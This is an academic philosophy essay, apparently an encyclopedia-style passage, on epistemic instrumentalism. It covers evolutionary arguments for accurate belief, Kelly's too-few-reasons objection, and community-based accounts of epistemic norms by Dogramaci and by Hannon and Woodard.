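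All these calculations use the chooser's own probabilities. If she is wildly wrong about how reliable tipsters are, she will expect to gain from their tips but may lose steadily. One of Hosiasson's arguments avoids this problem by assuming that the probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, in which case the actual gains with more evidence are at least as large as those with less. An instrumentalist needs some reason to think that people's expectations fit the world that well, and evolution is an obvious candidate.

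### Would natural selection make us accurate?

Quine remarked that creatures that reason badly from experience have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". McGrath points out that Kornblith used the remark in 2021 to defend the claim that nature, rather than what we care about, sets the standard of reliability for knowledge. On his view, an animal's ways of picking up information must be reliable enough for its species to survive in its environment.

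Beliefs may be reliable enough for survival and still contain a good deal of error. Stich gave the example of an animal that eats many kinds of food. If it wrongly takes a food to be poisonous, it misses a meal, but if it wrongly takes a food to be safe, it may die. Selection might therefore favour animals that judge food to be poisonous too often. Psychologists have developed this idea into error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake is regularly more harmful than another, evolved minds will tend to make the less harmful one. Haselton and Buss used the theory to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest and women tend to underestimate men's willingness to commit.

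McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, reply that an animal can be cautious without believing anything false. We look before crossing a road even when we are almost sure that nothing is coming, because we believe that something *might* be. Suppose an animal gains 1 point from eating a good berry and loses 100 from eating a poisonous one. Eating a berry with a 5% chance of being poisonous then has an expected value of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 points, so the animal should leave it alone even if it estimates the risk perfectly. As with Alice's umbrella, the harm from a mistake affects the threshold for action, while the estimate of risk can stay accurate.

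This reply works only for minds that can keep an estimate separate from a policy for acting on it. A simpler animal might have only a "poison" signal that goes off too easily. But McKay and Dennett also doubt that a system could mislead its owner for long if the owner could check. Systematic falsehoods last only where the rest of the mind can't learn to discount them. People who wear lenses that invert or distort what they see, for example, make serious mistakes at first but adjust within days.

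### The "fitness beats truth" results

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) argues, more radically, that natural selection almost never favours senses that represent the structure of the world.

One paper describes an imaginary creature that eats a substance called stuph and sees only light grey and dark grey. If more stuph is always better, the creature will do well if it sees light grey for large amounts and dark grey for small ones. But if a medium amount is best and both extremes are bad, the successful creature sees light grey for medium amounts and dark grey for both extremes, so its perceptions don't preserve the order of the quantities. In real life, a medium amount is often best. The paper gives the example of humans, who need air with an oxygen level between 19.5% and 23.5%.

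They then count the ways in which payoffs could depend on the world, leaving out those in which no state earns the highest payoff. With ten states of the world and ten levels of payoff, their formulas give about 6.5 billion possibilities. Only about 97,000 of these, or roughly one in 67,000, preserve the order of the states, and the proportion approaches zero as the numbers of states and payoff levels grow. They prove similar results for three other kinds of structure, including symmetries. They conclude that perception is like a computer desktop, whose icons guide the user without resembling the circuits underneath.

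This count treats every assignment of payoffs as equally likely. Most of the 6.5 billion assignments vary erratically, so that nine berries might be beneficial, ten harmful and eleven beneficial again. Real payoffs are usually smoother. Prakash and colleagues reply that their measure is the standard unbiased one and that anyone who prefers another has to derive it from the logic of natural selection. They answer the suggestion that payoffs might *nearly* preserve the world's structure by arguing that payoffs would also nearly preserve countless structures that the world lacks.

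A more serious difficulty is that each calculation uses a single payoff function, and animals have many. In the paper's own example, eucalyptus leaves are valuable to a hungry koala and useless to a sated one looking for a mate. Suppose the creature in the calculations does best with a lot of stuph when it is hungry and a medium amount when it isn't. If the shades it sees mark only medium amounts, it will choose badly whenever it is hungry. If it could see three shades, one for each amount, it could choose well in both conditions. As Levinstein argued about credences, information that has to serve many purposes is more useful if it tracks the facts than if it tracks one purpose.

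Hoffman and Prakash included an earlier objection in *Objects of consciousness*. When a tiger charges at you, the critic says, "truth works in the service of fitness". On their theory, a person who sees a tiger is responding to something real that almost certainly doesn't resemble a tiger. Even if that is right, someone who sees the tiger and persuades himself that it is a rabbit will still get hurt. The theory challenges the idea that we perceive the world as it is, but it gives nobody a practical reason to ignore their senses.

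### Positive illusions

The hardest cases for an instrumentalist are false beliefs that help people simply by being believed. McKay and Dennett look for false beliefs that evolved because they were useful. To qualify, a belief must have been systematically advantageous in the past, so one man's mistake about the time of a flight that crashed doesn't count, even though it saved his life. It must also be a genuine belief rather than a cautious policy, and it must itself have been useful rather than a by-product of a useful system. McKay and Dennett conclude that, of the candidates they consider, only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs of the kind people hold about themselves, meet these conditions.

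McKay and Dennett (2009), in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, report that some commentators on their work found no convincing evidence of any useful false beliefs, while others thought the evidence was so obvious and widespread that nobody should presume otherwise.

If people who think well of themselves are happier, this may be because they have more to be pleased about. A woman who rates herself 8 out of 10 as a driver, and is an 8, has a favourable opinion of her driving but no illusion about it. To test whether illusions make people happier, researchers would have to measure how good people actually are and compare people of equal ability who rate themselves differently. Even a finding that illusions make people happier today would not show that they helped our ancestors to have children, which is what the evolutionary claim requires.

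An instrumentalist, though, is concerned with the benefits today. If some illusions are useful, they are exceptions that Good and Levinstein exclude by assumption. In other cases, accuracy helps on average whenever a belief might change a choice whose outcome depends on the facts. When no choice depends on a belief, as with Lee's agnosticism about the climate, the theorems give no reason to expect a practical gain from correcting it.

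### From selection to "ought"

Even if Quine is right that evolution gave us a capacity for accurate belief, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to use it well. McKay and Dennett borrow the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of biological function, on which the function of an organ or system is what its predecessors did that explains why it exists. On this account, the function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, although hardly any sperm ever does. The rest fall short of a standard, but it would be absurd to say that they ought to meet it. If our capacity for belief has the function of producing truths, a false belief falls short of a standard in the same sense, but this doesn't explain why we ought to meet that standard.

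The inference could also justify errors. If Haselton and Buss are right, selection gave men a tendency to misread women's intentions because it led to more children, but that doesn't give any man a reason to misread them. McGrath accepts for the sake of argument that nature sets the standards for knowledge, but says we can still ask whether to care about meeting them, just as we can ask why we should care about the law or fashion. He adds that if nature's standards didn't serve our goals, that might even be a reason to reduce their influence on our lives.

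Survival can give a person reasons, but it does so because she wants to survive. A woman who intends to have no children still has good reason to find out which berries are poisonous, because she wants to stay alive. So an instrumentalist who appeals to survival is again relying, like Kornblith, on what people want.

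## Cases where following the evidence serves no goal

If epistemic norms bind people because of what they want, the norms should not bind a person when following the evidence would get her nothing she wants. In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that they bind her even then. Philosophers call his argument the too-few-reasons objection because, if Kelly is right, instrumentalists recognise fewer reasons for belief than people have.

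Some of the cases concern trivia, such as the number of blades of grass on a stranger's lawn. Kelly's example is whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. He doesn't care, and knowing wouldn't help or hinder any of his projects. Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, quote his view that if he stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has strong epistemic reasons to believe it, the same reasons he would have if he had gone looking for the answer.

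Other cases concern things people would rather not know. Kelly hasn't seen a film and wants the ending to surprise him. In Côté-Bouchard's version, Max has missed the finale of his favourite television series and plans to watch the repeat tonight. A colleague who thinks Max has already seen it shouts that a certain character dies. Believing her will spoil Max's evening, but he seems to have an epistemic reason to believe her.

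More is at stake in a case adapted from the philosopher John Heil. A husband has strong evidence that his wife is having an affair, including hotel receipts in her coat. He wants above all to stay married, and the marriage will survive only if he doesn't believe she is cheating. He may have excellent practical reasons not to think about the receipts, but the receipts are still evidence of an affair.

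The argument runs as follows:

1. If instrumentalism is true, a person has an epistemic reason to believe something only if believing it would serve one of her goals.
2. Sometimes a person has strong evidence for something although believing it would serve none of her goals.
3. In such cases she still has an epistemic reason to believe it.
4. So instrumentalism is false.

Everyone can agree that Kelly would fall short of a standard if he ignored the evidence about Russell, just as a blackjack player who is trying to lose can still make a bad bet. But premise 3 refutes instrumentalism about the source of epistemic norms only if it means that the standard binds him. Lee, the agnostic about climate change, is in much the same position, so anyone unsure whether Lee was doing something he really ought not to do should also be unsure about premise 3. Most instrumentalists, however, have accepted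 premise 3 and looked for a goal that Kelly overlooked.

### Does every truth have some value?

A general desire for truth might be the goal in cases of unwelcome truths. The husband may want to know whether his wife is faithful but want even more to stay married, so he has a reason to believe what the evidence supports, but his other reasons outweigh it. Berker (2011), in *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, points out that this doesn't help with trivia, where Kelly seems to have no desire for the truth, rather than one hidden by a competing goal.

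Worsnip adds that a desire for the truth on every subject would give us reasons we don't have. He has no interest in the number of unicycles in Mexico City. If he had that desire, he would have a reason to find out, but he plainly has no significant reason to do so. Yet if he came across strong evidence that there are 5,327, he would have a strong reason to believe it. A defender might answer that the reason to investigate is tiny and investigating takes a lot of effort, whereas believing takes none. That would explain why Worsnip should believe the figure and not bother to investigate, but it would make his reason to believe as tiny as his reason to investigate.

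The strength of our reasons to follow evidence is hard to explain by saying that true beliefs are valuable whether or not anyone wants them. McGrath doubts that his true belief that a ball of dust on his floor last Tuesday was two inches long makes the world any better. If it does, the improvement is too small to explain why good evidence about the dust gives him a strong reason for belief. The proposal also supports the wrong beliefs. Worsnip imagines an angel who will let you discern the truth on every other subject if you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Accepting would bring you an enormous number of true beliefs, and it might make sense to try, but believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would still be epistemically irrational.

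Berker describes how Grimm presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If only truths on matters of interest are valuable, we have no basis for criticising beliefs about trivia. But we do criticise them. For example, if someone idly counts the specks of dust on her desk, loses concentration and settles on eighteen, her belief is unjustified. If all truths are valuable, then knowing the number of specks must be valuable too, which Grimm considers deeply implausible. Berker notes that the number may begin to interest her once she starts counting, so a trivial belief that she forms automatically would be a better example.

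A person might also acquire the goal simply by having beliefs, if beliefs by their nature aim at truth. Kelly replies that hearts aim at pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has that aim. The suggestion wouldn't apply to Lee anyway, who has evidence for a proposition he doesn't yet believe.

### Any truth might matter later

In 2007 Mark Schroeder proposed that the goals people already have are enough to give them a reason to follow the evidence, because nobody can be sure which truths will turn out to serve those goals. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, gives the example that Delaware's official beverage is milk. You probably don't care, but one day that could be the answer to the million-dollar question on a quiz show. Errors can also lead to other errors. In Schroeder's example, Mary wants new shoes, and a mistake about the number of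 Jupiter's moons might lead to a series of further mistakes, one of which stops her from getting them.

These reasons exist, but they are small. If the chance of meeting the Delaware question is one in a billion, knowing the answer is worth a tenth of a cent. That may be enough when believing takes no effort, and Willoughby observes that believing what the evidence shows often takes less effort than resisting it. Even these small reasons disappear if Max cares only about getting through the working day and watching his programme, and an all-powerful god ensures that his belief about the character never affects either.

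Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, finds a deeper flaw. If any chance of a benefit gives a person a reason, then people also have reasons to believe things against the evidence. Someone who insists that Delaware's official beverage is gin might amuse a stranger who later offers her a job, but nobody thinks this gives her a reason to believe it. Schroeder therefore has to explain why we notice slight reasons to follow the evidence but overlook slight reasons to defy it. He suggests, roughly, that we pay special attention to reasons a person has just because she is engaged in believing. But if there are such reasons, Max has them, and they answer Kelly's objection without the appeal to quiz shows.

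Willoughby treats the two kinds of reason as equally weak. That isn't quite right, because quiz shows reward correct answers more often than incorrect ones, but a difference worth a fraction of a cent can't explain why evidence seems decisive to us. Schroeder has shown at most that nearly everyone nearly always has *some* practical reason to believe a trivial truth.

### Following the evidence as a policy

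In 2007 Adam Leite gave a different answer. He argued that a person's goals are served overall by accepting norms that commend believing on good evidence, even when she has no good instrumental reason to believe. According to Willoughby, Côté-Bouchard grounds a similar policy in a single goal. On this view, everyone necessarily wants to act on genuine reasons, and nobody can do that reliably without generally following epistemic norms. The husband, for example, wants to do what he really has most reason to do about his marriage, so a habit of judging accurately is useful to him.

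Both proposals face the "rule worship" objection that ethicists have long made to rule utilitarianism. If we adopted a rule only because following it usually does good, it is unclear why we should follow it when we can see that following it will do no good. Worsnip thinks the problem is worse for belief than for action. In ethics, we can at least argue that nobody should act in ways that would be disastrous if everyone did the same. He sees no comparable reason to believe the figure about unicycles.

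Willoughby turns the objection into a dilemma. Suppose that believing the truth about the grass helps you, even slightly, to keep up a habit you will need when something important is at stake. Then the belief serves a goal on this occasion, and we don't need to mention a policy. If it doesn't help at all, someone who says you should believe it anyway is recommending something that serves no goal, and is no longer an instrumentalist. Brad Hooker answers a similar dilemma in ethics by saying that an act is right because it conforms to the best usable rules, even when another act would do more good. Willoughby replies that, applied to belief, this answer would make a belief right whether or not there was any instrumental reason for it, which instrumentalists deny.

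Part of Leite's position survives the first half of the dilemma. A person who makes exceptions whenever the truth is dull or painful may lose the ability to follow the evidence when she needs to. But one exception rarely ruins a habit, and some people have no use for the habit. Willoughby imagines aliens whose only goal is never to conform to epistemic norms.

### Evidence without obligation

Leite also suggested a way to reject premise 3. As Brössel and colleagues explain, he separates what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. A botanist's careful count of blades of grass supports a certain number whether or not anyone cares. Instrumentalists need only explain why anyone ought to believe that number, and they can say that someone who doesn't care has no obligation to believe it.

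Kelly (2007), in *Evidence and Normativity*, replied that "there is no gap" between possessing evidence that something is true and possessing reasons to think that it is true. On his view, to call something evidence is already to say that it counts in favour of believing. It would be odd to tell a friend, "I have strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, but no reason to think so." But the oddity doesn't settle the dispute about authority, because "reason to think so" could mean a consideration that makes the proposition likely, and Leite agrees that there is one. Buckley (2024), in *Against Evidential Minimalism*, denies that strong evidence and a normative reason to believe are as closely connected as Kelly supposes. Kelly needs the connection to hold even when the believer has nothing to gain, but premise 3 asserts exactly this, so anyone who doubts the premise will also doubt his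 reply.

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argued in 2018 that evidence alone is not a reason to believe something. Your evidence supports the claim that either grass is green or the moon is made of paper. Until a moment ago you had never considered this claim, so you didn't believe it, and you did nothing wrong. Steglich-Petersen concludes that evidence permits belief without requiring it, and he takes reasons to be considerations that help to make something required. On his view, you ought to believe what the evidence supports only if you have a practical reason to find out the answer, as you might if you were wondering whether your lawn repair kit harms the environment.

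Worsnip first answers that a consideration can be a reason without requiring anything. Someone who could permissibly become either an artist or a doctor has good reasons for each choice, and those reasons help make each choice permissible. Second, he limits the example about the moon to claims that nobody has raised. Once you are asking yourself whether something is true, you will believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, and if you have decisive evidence that it is true, only believing it seems acceptable. Max and the husband have both been made to think about the question, so Steglich-Petersen's example doesn't apply to the cases that matter. But we again have to rely on how the case strikes us to judge whether a person with nothing to gain would violate a binding norm by suspending judgement.

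### The argument from coincidence

Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, concedes that the traditional arguments for instrumentalism, which appeal to naturalism and motivation, won't persuade its opponents. He argues instead from the fact that believing in accordance with the evidence has practical value and that there are also reasons to do it. If the reasons don't come from the practical value, it is an embarrassing coincidence that the two go together. Willoughby argues similarly that people learned to value following the evidence because it is so useful, and that on Kelly's view they were then lucky to discover that it was also worth doing for unrelated reasons.

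The coincidence is less troubling if the two facts have a common explanation. Worsnip describes a tiger baring its teeth and preparing to pounce. You have good reasons to be afraid, and fear usually helps people escape. Both are true because the tiger is dangerous. But the reasons don't depend on fear being useful. If tigers could smell fear, and being afraid made an attack more likely, fear would be worse than useless, but the bared teeth would still be a reason for it. One could say the same about evidence. It indicates how things are, which explains both why it is a reason to believe and why people who follow it generally get what they want.

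Cowie could ask why evidence that something is true should give anyone a reason to believe it if the truth were of no use to them. The question is fair, and Kelly's appeal to our verdicts about Russell doesn't answer it. But Cowie's argument concerns ordinary cases, in which evidence and usefulness coincide, so it can't settle whether Kelly is right about the exceptions. Müller and Díaz also attribute to Cowie a direct reply to the exceptions, that the relevant aims are the ones a person *should* have. He would then need to explain why someone should aim at the truth about Russell's handedness.

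### Accuracy as an embedded goal

In 2018, Nathaniel Sharadin proposed that instrumentalists stop searching for an instrumental reason to follow the evidence in every case and instead explain why people mistakenly think there always is one. A year later he defended a more cautious position, that whenever there is an epistemic reason to believe something, there is also an instrumental reason to believe it, and that philosophers should stay silent about whether the two are the same reason. Willoughby objects that this position is easier to defend only because it doesn't say what epistemic reasons are, which is what everyone wanted to know. He prefers Sharadin's earlier proposal and has developed it furthest.

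Willoughby calls health an *embedded goal*, meaning one that promotes a wide variety of a person's other goals. A few people value health for its own sake, but everyone else also has reason to look after theirs, because it helps with things like a career, a marriage or dancing. A person can have an embedded goal without desiring it or even being able to think of it. A child playing his first game of chess wants to win, and castling would help him, so castling is one of his embedded goals even though he has never heard of it. This lets Willoughby answer Mathew Lockard's objection that young children and animals seem to have rational and irrational beliefs although they lack the concept of truth and so can't desire it.

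Reasons that come from embedded goals are steadier than those that come from passing wishes. Someone who wants to go for a walk has a reason to put on sunscreen, but loses it if she decides to watch television instead. Her reasons to stay healthy persist whichever she does. Embedded goals also differ in how widely they apply. Most people today have reason to earn money, while a prehistoric toolmaker had reason to gather resources but not to earn money.

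Willoughby argues that conforming to epistemic norms is among people's most deeply embedded goals. They need accurate beliefs to find coffee and to plan years ahead. They want others to trust their word, and they want to deserve that trust. If they stopped believing in the cars on the road, they would have to act as if they still did, and most of them couldn't keep that up. Their particular goals change constantly, but the pressure to follow the evidence remains because it comes from all their goals together. Willoughby presents his account in terms of what people want, but it would work as well if all reasons came from morality, since moral people also need to know what is going on.

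Willoughby doesn't claim that this pressure is always present. Even health gives no reasons to someone in unbearable, permanent pain who only wants the pain to stop. Tools are rarely useful in every situation, and he thinks it would be extraordinary if epistemic norms were.

Willoughby's reply to Kelly therefore depends on how unusual the person is. The ordinary Max has many goals that believing his colleague would serve. If he refused to believe her, she might feel distrusted and think less of him. "Idealized Max" has only one goal, to believe that the character survived. Willoughby says that Idealized Max has no epistemic reason to believe his colleague, and is neither epistemically rational nor irrational in ignoring her. Most philosophers would supposedly disagree, which Willoughby explains as the overuse of a good rule of thumb. We say "because it's healthy" without adding "if you want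 to be healthy", since almost everyone has reason to be. We treat epistemic reasons as universal on the same grounds, which misleads us only about creatures unlike anyone who has ever lived.

The reply about Idealized Max is stronger than the reply about ordinary Max. Max's colleague would be content if he groaned and changed the subject. Her feelings also have no particular connection to evidence. The same wish for good relations would give Max a reason to believe a baseless rumour if everyone in his office believed it. He could also read the spoiler alone on a train, where good relations with her would not be at stake.

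Müller and Díaz asked 189 members of the American public about similar cases, giving each person one of three stories. In one, Nancy has no desire to know Delaware's official beverage and hears it from a reliable friend. They then ran a second survey with 301 people. In each survey, more than half rejected some part of the set-up. In the first, 69 said that the person in the story would prefer a true belief to a false one, and 24 said that the person had other goals a true belief would promote. The corresponding numbers in the second were 106 and 61. Müller and Díaz infer that intuitively convincing cases of indifference are quite rare, which fits Willoughby's claim that they are more unusual than philosophers suppose. However, some of those who rejected part of the set-up (50 in the first survey and 65 in the second) denied that the person had reliable information.

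The researchers excluded participants who thought that the person was interested in the truth, preferred true beliefs or lacked good information. The rest tended to agree that she ought to believe what she had been told, with averages of about 5.5 and 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. So people other than philosophers share Kelly's verdict. The best predictor of this verdict was agreement that she *should* prefer to believe in line with the available information. Müller and Díaz take this to support instrumentalists who appeal to the aims people should have. But Kelly could also accept that she should have this preference. Someone who thinks Nancy ought to believe her friend will naturally think she ought to be disposed to believe her, so the correlation doesn't show which opinion is based on the other.

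### From the policy to the particular belief

Willoughby can say that the husband has an epistemic reason to believe in the affair, because he needs an accurate view of his life for many purposes, but that his wish to stay married outweighs it. Trivial truths are harder for Willoughby to account for. A walk does my health some good even when I don't feel like walking, but it is less clear that believing the truth about Russell's left hand serves any of my other goals. If it does, because there is a remote chance I will need it or because it keeps me in practice, the reason is as slight as Schroeder's. If it doesn't, Willoughby faces his own dilemma about policies.

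McGrath's comparison with seat belts shows why weak reasons are not enough. In the driveway, where there is no real danger, the policy of always wearing a seat belt gives him only a weak reason to buckle up. He argues that reasons derived from policies of this kind are always that weak, because in the driveway we see such a reason by itself. Seeing the cat on the bookshelf seems to be a conclusive reason to stop believing that it is outside, so its force must come from something other than a policy. Willoughby's comparison with health has the same consequence, since the reason to eat vegetables on any one evening is easily outweighed.

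A policy could give someone a strong reason to comply in a particular case if a single lapse would destroy the policy. A recovering smoker, for example, may have a strong reason to refuse one cigarette. McGrath answers that our habits of belief are hardly ever that fragile, and that nobody would lose touch with reality by ignoring the evidence about the cat.

The derived reason would also be the wrong kind of reason. If you ask him why he is buckling up in the driveway, he will naturally mention his policy, because if he said only "I'm in a moving car," you could reply that it is moving very slowly. But his reason for changing his mind about the cat concerns only the cat.

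In *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper defend a version of instrumentalism that doesn't rely on a policy. As McGrath describes it, a reason to have a true belief about the cat's whereabouts becomes a reason to hold the belief that the evidence supports, and stronger evidence makes that reason stronger. He objects that the strength of the reason then also depends on how important the question is. For simplicity, suppose we multiply the question's importance by the probability of the answer given the evidence. Someone for whom the importance is 9 and the probability is 60% has a reason of strength 5.4, and so does someone for whom the importance is 6 and the probability is 90%. Intuitively, the second person has the stronger reason to believe the answer. Someone for whom the question has no importance has no reason at all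 to believe the answer, so the problem of the blades of grass remains.

### What instrumentalists have to accept

Leite separates support from obligation, which gives instrumentalists a better answer to McGrath than policies alone can. Seeing the cat is conclusive evidence in the sense that it rules out the cat's being outside, whatever anyone's goals are. How much it matters that McGrath believe accordingly is a separate question, and the answer might be "not much". The distinction also explains why he mentions the cat rather than his policy. People who ask for a reason to believe something usually want to know whether it is true, and they couldn't learn that from his policy.

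A drawback of this view is that evidence has very little authority over people who have no use for it. The husband is bound to accept even overwhelming evidence only to the extent that doing so serves him. Lee falls short of a standard but has at most a weak reason to do better, and Idealized Max has none. Kelly, McGrath and Worsnip all think that evidence by itself gives people more reason than this.

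Worsnip considers a softer version of instrumentalism, which he thinks may be the best one. On this version, someone has an epistemic reason if she would have a binding reason were her goal to believe the truth on the matter. Lee then has epistemic reasons, though they may not bind him. Worsnip worries that we could define "counter-epistemic" reasons in the same way, as those that would bind someone whose goal was to believe falsehoods, and nobody deserves criticism for ignoring those. On Willoughby's account, the two kinds differ because accuracy serves nearly everything that people want, while hardly anyone has a general use for error. It therefore makes sense that we keep track of epistemic reasons and have no word for the other kind. This explains why people criticise Lee, but it doesn't show that he has a binding reason to listen.

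An instrumentalist who accepts all this has to say that ordinary judgements about reasons are wrong in some cases and exaggerated in many more. Worsnip thinks only large theoretical advantages could justify such a revision, and that instrumentalists don't have them. Instrumentalists often say their view is less mysterious than its rivals. But they start from the principle that a person has a reason to believe what would further her goals, which Worsnip finds no more natural or scientific than the principle that she has a reason to believe what her evidence supports. Instrumentalists also rely on facts about what the evidence supports, which they don't explain by anyone's goals.

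Willoughby would reply that the revision is small because it changes our verdicts only about imaginary creatures. That is true of the claim that some believers have no epistemic reasons at all, but the claim about strength applies to everyone who has ever come across good evidence on a subject that made no difference to them.

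## Shared goals as the source of epistemic norms

In *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, Hannon and Woodard propose that epistemic norms serve the goals of whole communities, and so can apply to someone who gains nothing by following them. If a man doesn't care which mushrooms are poisonous, his neighbours still have good reason to care how he forms beliefs about mushrooms, because they may ask him one day. Hannon and Woodard think instrumentalists struggled with cases like the unwelcome spoiler because they looked only at the goals of the person forming the belief.

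In 2021, Michelle Dyke proposed that epistemic reasons are practical reasons that arise from the aims of the collectives we belong to. Kelly may not care whether Russell was left-handed, but on Dyke's view he still has a reason to believe it, because the relevant aim is the community's. She also claims an advantage over Kornblith. When a husband would be happier ignoring the evidence of his wife's affair, his practical and epistemic reasons seem different in kind. Kornblith has to derive both from the husband's own goals, while Dyke can derive the practical reasons from his goals and the epistemic ones from the community's.

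Willoughby objects that Dyke doesn't explain how belonging to a community gives someone a reason to pursue its goals. She doesn't require members to share the goals or endorse the community. But a man doesn't acquire a reason to pursue sexist ends just by belonging to a community that has them. Willoughby agrees that some people want to help their communities. He wants to help philosophers understand the world, for example, and he can't do that if he reasons badly. But then his reason to follow epistemic norms comes from his own goal rather than from his membership in the community.

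In response to this objection, Hannon and Woodard still base epistemic norms on the community's goals, but they give up the claim that those goals give every member a reason to follow the norms.

### Why people need to share rules

Hannon and Woodard start from the fact that people need true beliefs for almost everything they do. Nobody can discover all of these alone, so our welfare depends on what others tell us. When the truth is hard to find, others will often be tempted to settle for too little evidence, and when it is unpleasant, to believe what they would like to be true. Hannon and Woodard call this "the problem of irresponsible believers", and they think that to solve it, a community must get its members to follow the same rules for forming beliefs.

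They take this last step from Dogramaci (2012), who began *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations* by asking what we would lose if words like "irrational" disappeared. Some of our verdicts don't fit the obvious answer, that we use these words to steer each other towards the truth. In a well-known example, Norman is clairvoyant without knowing it. His hunches are highly reliable, yet many philosophers call the beliefs he bases on them irrational. They also call a man's beliefs rational when a demon is feeding him false experiences, although nearly everything he believes about his surroundings is wrong.

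Dogramaci's explanation is that when we call a belief irrational, we are evaluating the rule the person followed in forming it. Suppose a gambler believes, after a run of losses, that his luck is about to turn. If he drops this belief tonight and forms another like it tomorrow, he hasn't responded to our criticism. When we call his belief irrational, we press him to adopt our rule. Everyone does this to everyone else, so people's rules converge. They can then act as one another's "epistemic surrogates". If a hiker tells you that a bridge is out, you can believe her without seeing it yourself, because you would have drawn the same conclusion from what she saw.

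This also explains the verdict on Norman. We could find out whether to trust him by checking his reports against what we know from other sources, but doing this for every informant would be hopelessly inefficient. It is much easier to trust people who form beliefs as we do. So we criticise Norman for relying on unexplained hunches. We also tell him that the hunches are reliable, and he can then use them while following our rules. The demon's victim already follows our rules but needs better evidence.

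Dogramaci thinks this pressure can change how people reason in ways that argument can't. You might persuade a friend to stop trusting a newspaper by showing her its mistakes. But if she jumps to conclusions from very little data, showing her more data won't change how much she requires, whereas the sting of criticism might. He also cites psychologists' findings that people notice biases in others' reasoning but not in their own. This is useful to an instrumentalist, because the toaster buyer who flattered herself about how well she reasons had no way to discover the problem, but her neighbours might notice it and tell her.

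Dogramaci acknowledges that pooling conclusions without the evidence can lead people astray. Early polls in an American primary might show Hillary Clinton ahead, which supports the conclusion that the nominee will be a woman. Later polls might show Barack Obama ahead, which supports the conclusion that the nominee will be black. Someone who remembered only the two conclusions would expect a black woman to win. People therefore have to keep some of their evidence as well.

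Tebben and Waterman (2014), in *Epistemic Free Riders and Reasons to Trust Testimony*, object that people could enjoy the benefits of this practice without contributing to it. Correcting others takes time, so each person would be better off leaving it to everyone else, like a passenger who skips the fare on a train funded by other passengers. Graham, Bachman and colleagues (2015), in *Epistemic Evaluations*, reply that evaluating others can take almost no effort. Someone who makes an absurd claim, such as that Zargon made the universe out of a pizza in less than a day, may know what you think before you speak. How much a community also needs criticism that takes more effort is an empirical question.

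Tebben and Waterman also worry about people who change their basic rules under social pressure. If Barney adopts Abigail's rules only because she disapproves of his, he had no reason to change, and they infer that his new rules can't give him reasons for his beliefs. Graham and colleagues answer that how someone acquired a rule is a separate question from whether it now gives him reasons. This seems right, since most people acquired their rules in childhood without weighing the alternatives. But it means Dogramaci's account of social pressure doesn't explain where the reasons come from, and he doesn't say it does. In a footnote he accepts Kelly's argument that epistemic rationality is more than serving one's own goals, and he claims only that our practice of evaluating beliefs is useful. Hannon and Woodard want to derive the norms' binding force from that practice.

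### "In force because they are enforced"

Hannon and Woodard compare their view with J. L. Mackie's account of morality as a device for dealing with human problems. They hold that people invented epistemic norms too, though not arbitrarily, because nearly everyone faces the problem of irresponsible believers. They think we should judge the norms by how useful they are, and that it is a mistake to ask whether they are the *true* norms.

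Communities have to put useful epistemic norms into practice, and they do so through upbringing and sanctions. Parents and teachers tell children to give more evidence for what they say. Adults criticise careless believers and stop trusting what they report, and this loss of credibility can harm a person. Hannon and Woodard say that "epistemic norms are in force because they are enforced." On their view, a norm is in force for someone if others can appropriately hold her accountable for breaking it.

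The husband's friends and colleagues need to be able to rely on what people tell them, so they can't excuse everyone who finds the evidence unwelcome. His wish to stay married is therefore no defence, just as being late for work is no defence to a speeding charge. He probably also has a practical reason to face the facts, since he wants people to respect his judgement. And if his upbringing was at all normal, he has internalised the norm and will feel some shame at deceiving himself, whatever he gains by it.

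Hannon and Woodard borrow another idea from Bernard Williams's book *Truth and Truthfulness*. A community that depends on testimony does better if its members value accuracy and sincerity for their own sake. Someone who was careful about the truth only when it benefited her would be a poor informant, because you would have to work out whether it benefited her this time. So there are good instrumental reasons to raise people not to think of the norms instrumentally. This explains why the norms *seem* categorical better than anything in Kornblith, whose believer should notice that her reasons all come from her own projects.

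But another man might have neither the husband's desire for respect nor his sense of shame. For such cases Hannon and Woodard adopt a distinction from Allan Hazlett. A norm is *inescapable* if it applies to a person whatever her goals, and *strongly categorical* if it also gives her a reason to comply whatever her goals. They hold that epistemic norms are inescapable but not strongly categorical. Philippa Foot had made a similar point about morality and etiquette. Rude behaviour is still rude when the offender doesn't care about manners or about what people think of him.

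Dyke says that someone who ignores a clear body of evidence violates "socially entrenched standards of everyday reasoning", and Hannon and Woodard agree. Dyke concludes that the person has a reason to believe what the evidence supports, but Hannon and Woodard deny that this follows. This lets them avoid Willoughby's objection, though they have to reject the principle that if someone ought to do something, she has a reason to do it, which many philosophers regard as obvious.

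### Lapses that nobody will notice

Lee, the agnostic about climate change, never discusses the subject, so nobody will ever trust him less for his agnosticism. A norm can still apply to him, just as a ban on littering applies on an empty beach. Hannon and Woodard require only that criticism of Lee would be appropriate, so the slogan can't mean that a norm applies only to people who are caught breaking it.

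It is harder to say why criticism would be appropriate, since Lee passes on no false information and the community loses nothing. The best answer is probably that people can't tell in advance which lapses are harmless, and a community that excused the harmless ones would soon excuse others. This gives the community a good reason to make no exceptions, as a railway company has good reason to fine people without tickets even when the train is half empty. But it gives Lee no reason to update his beliefs. Hannon and Woodard share the worry about rule worship. They compare sticking to a policy when it does no good to following a map you reasonably believe will lead you astray, merely because the map is usually reliable. This is consistent with their view, because they don't claim that Lee has a reason to update.

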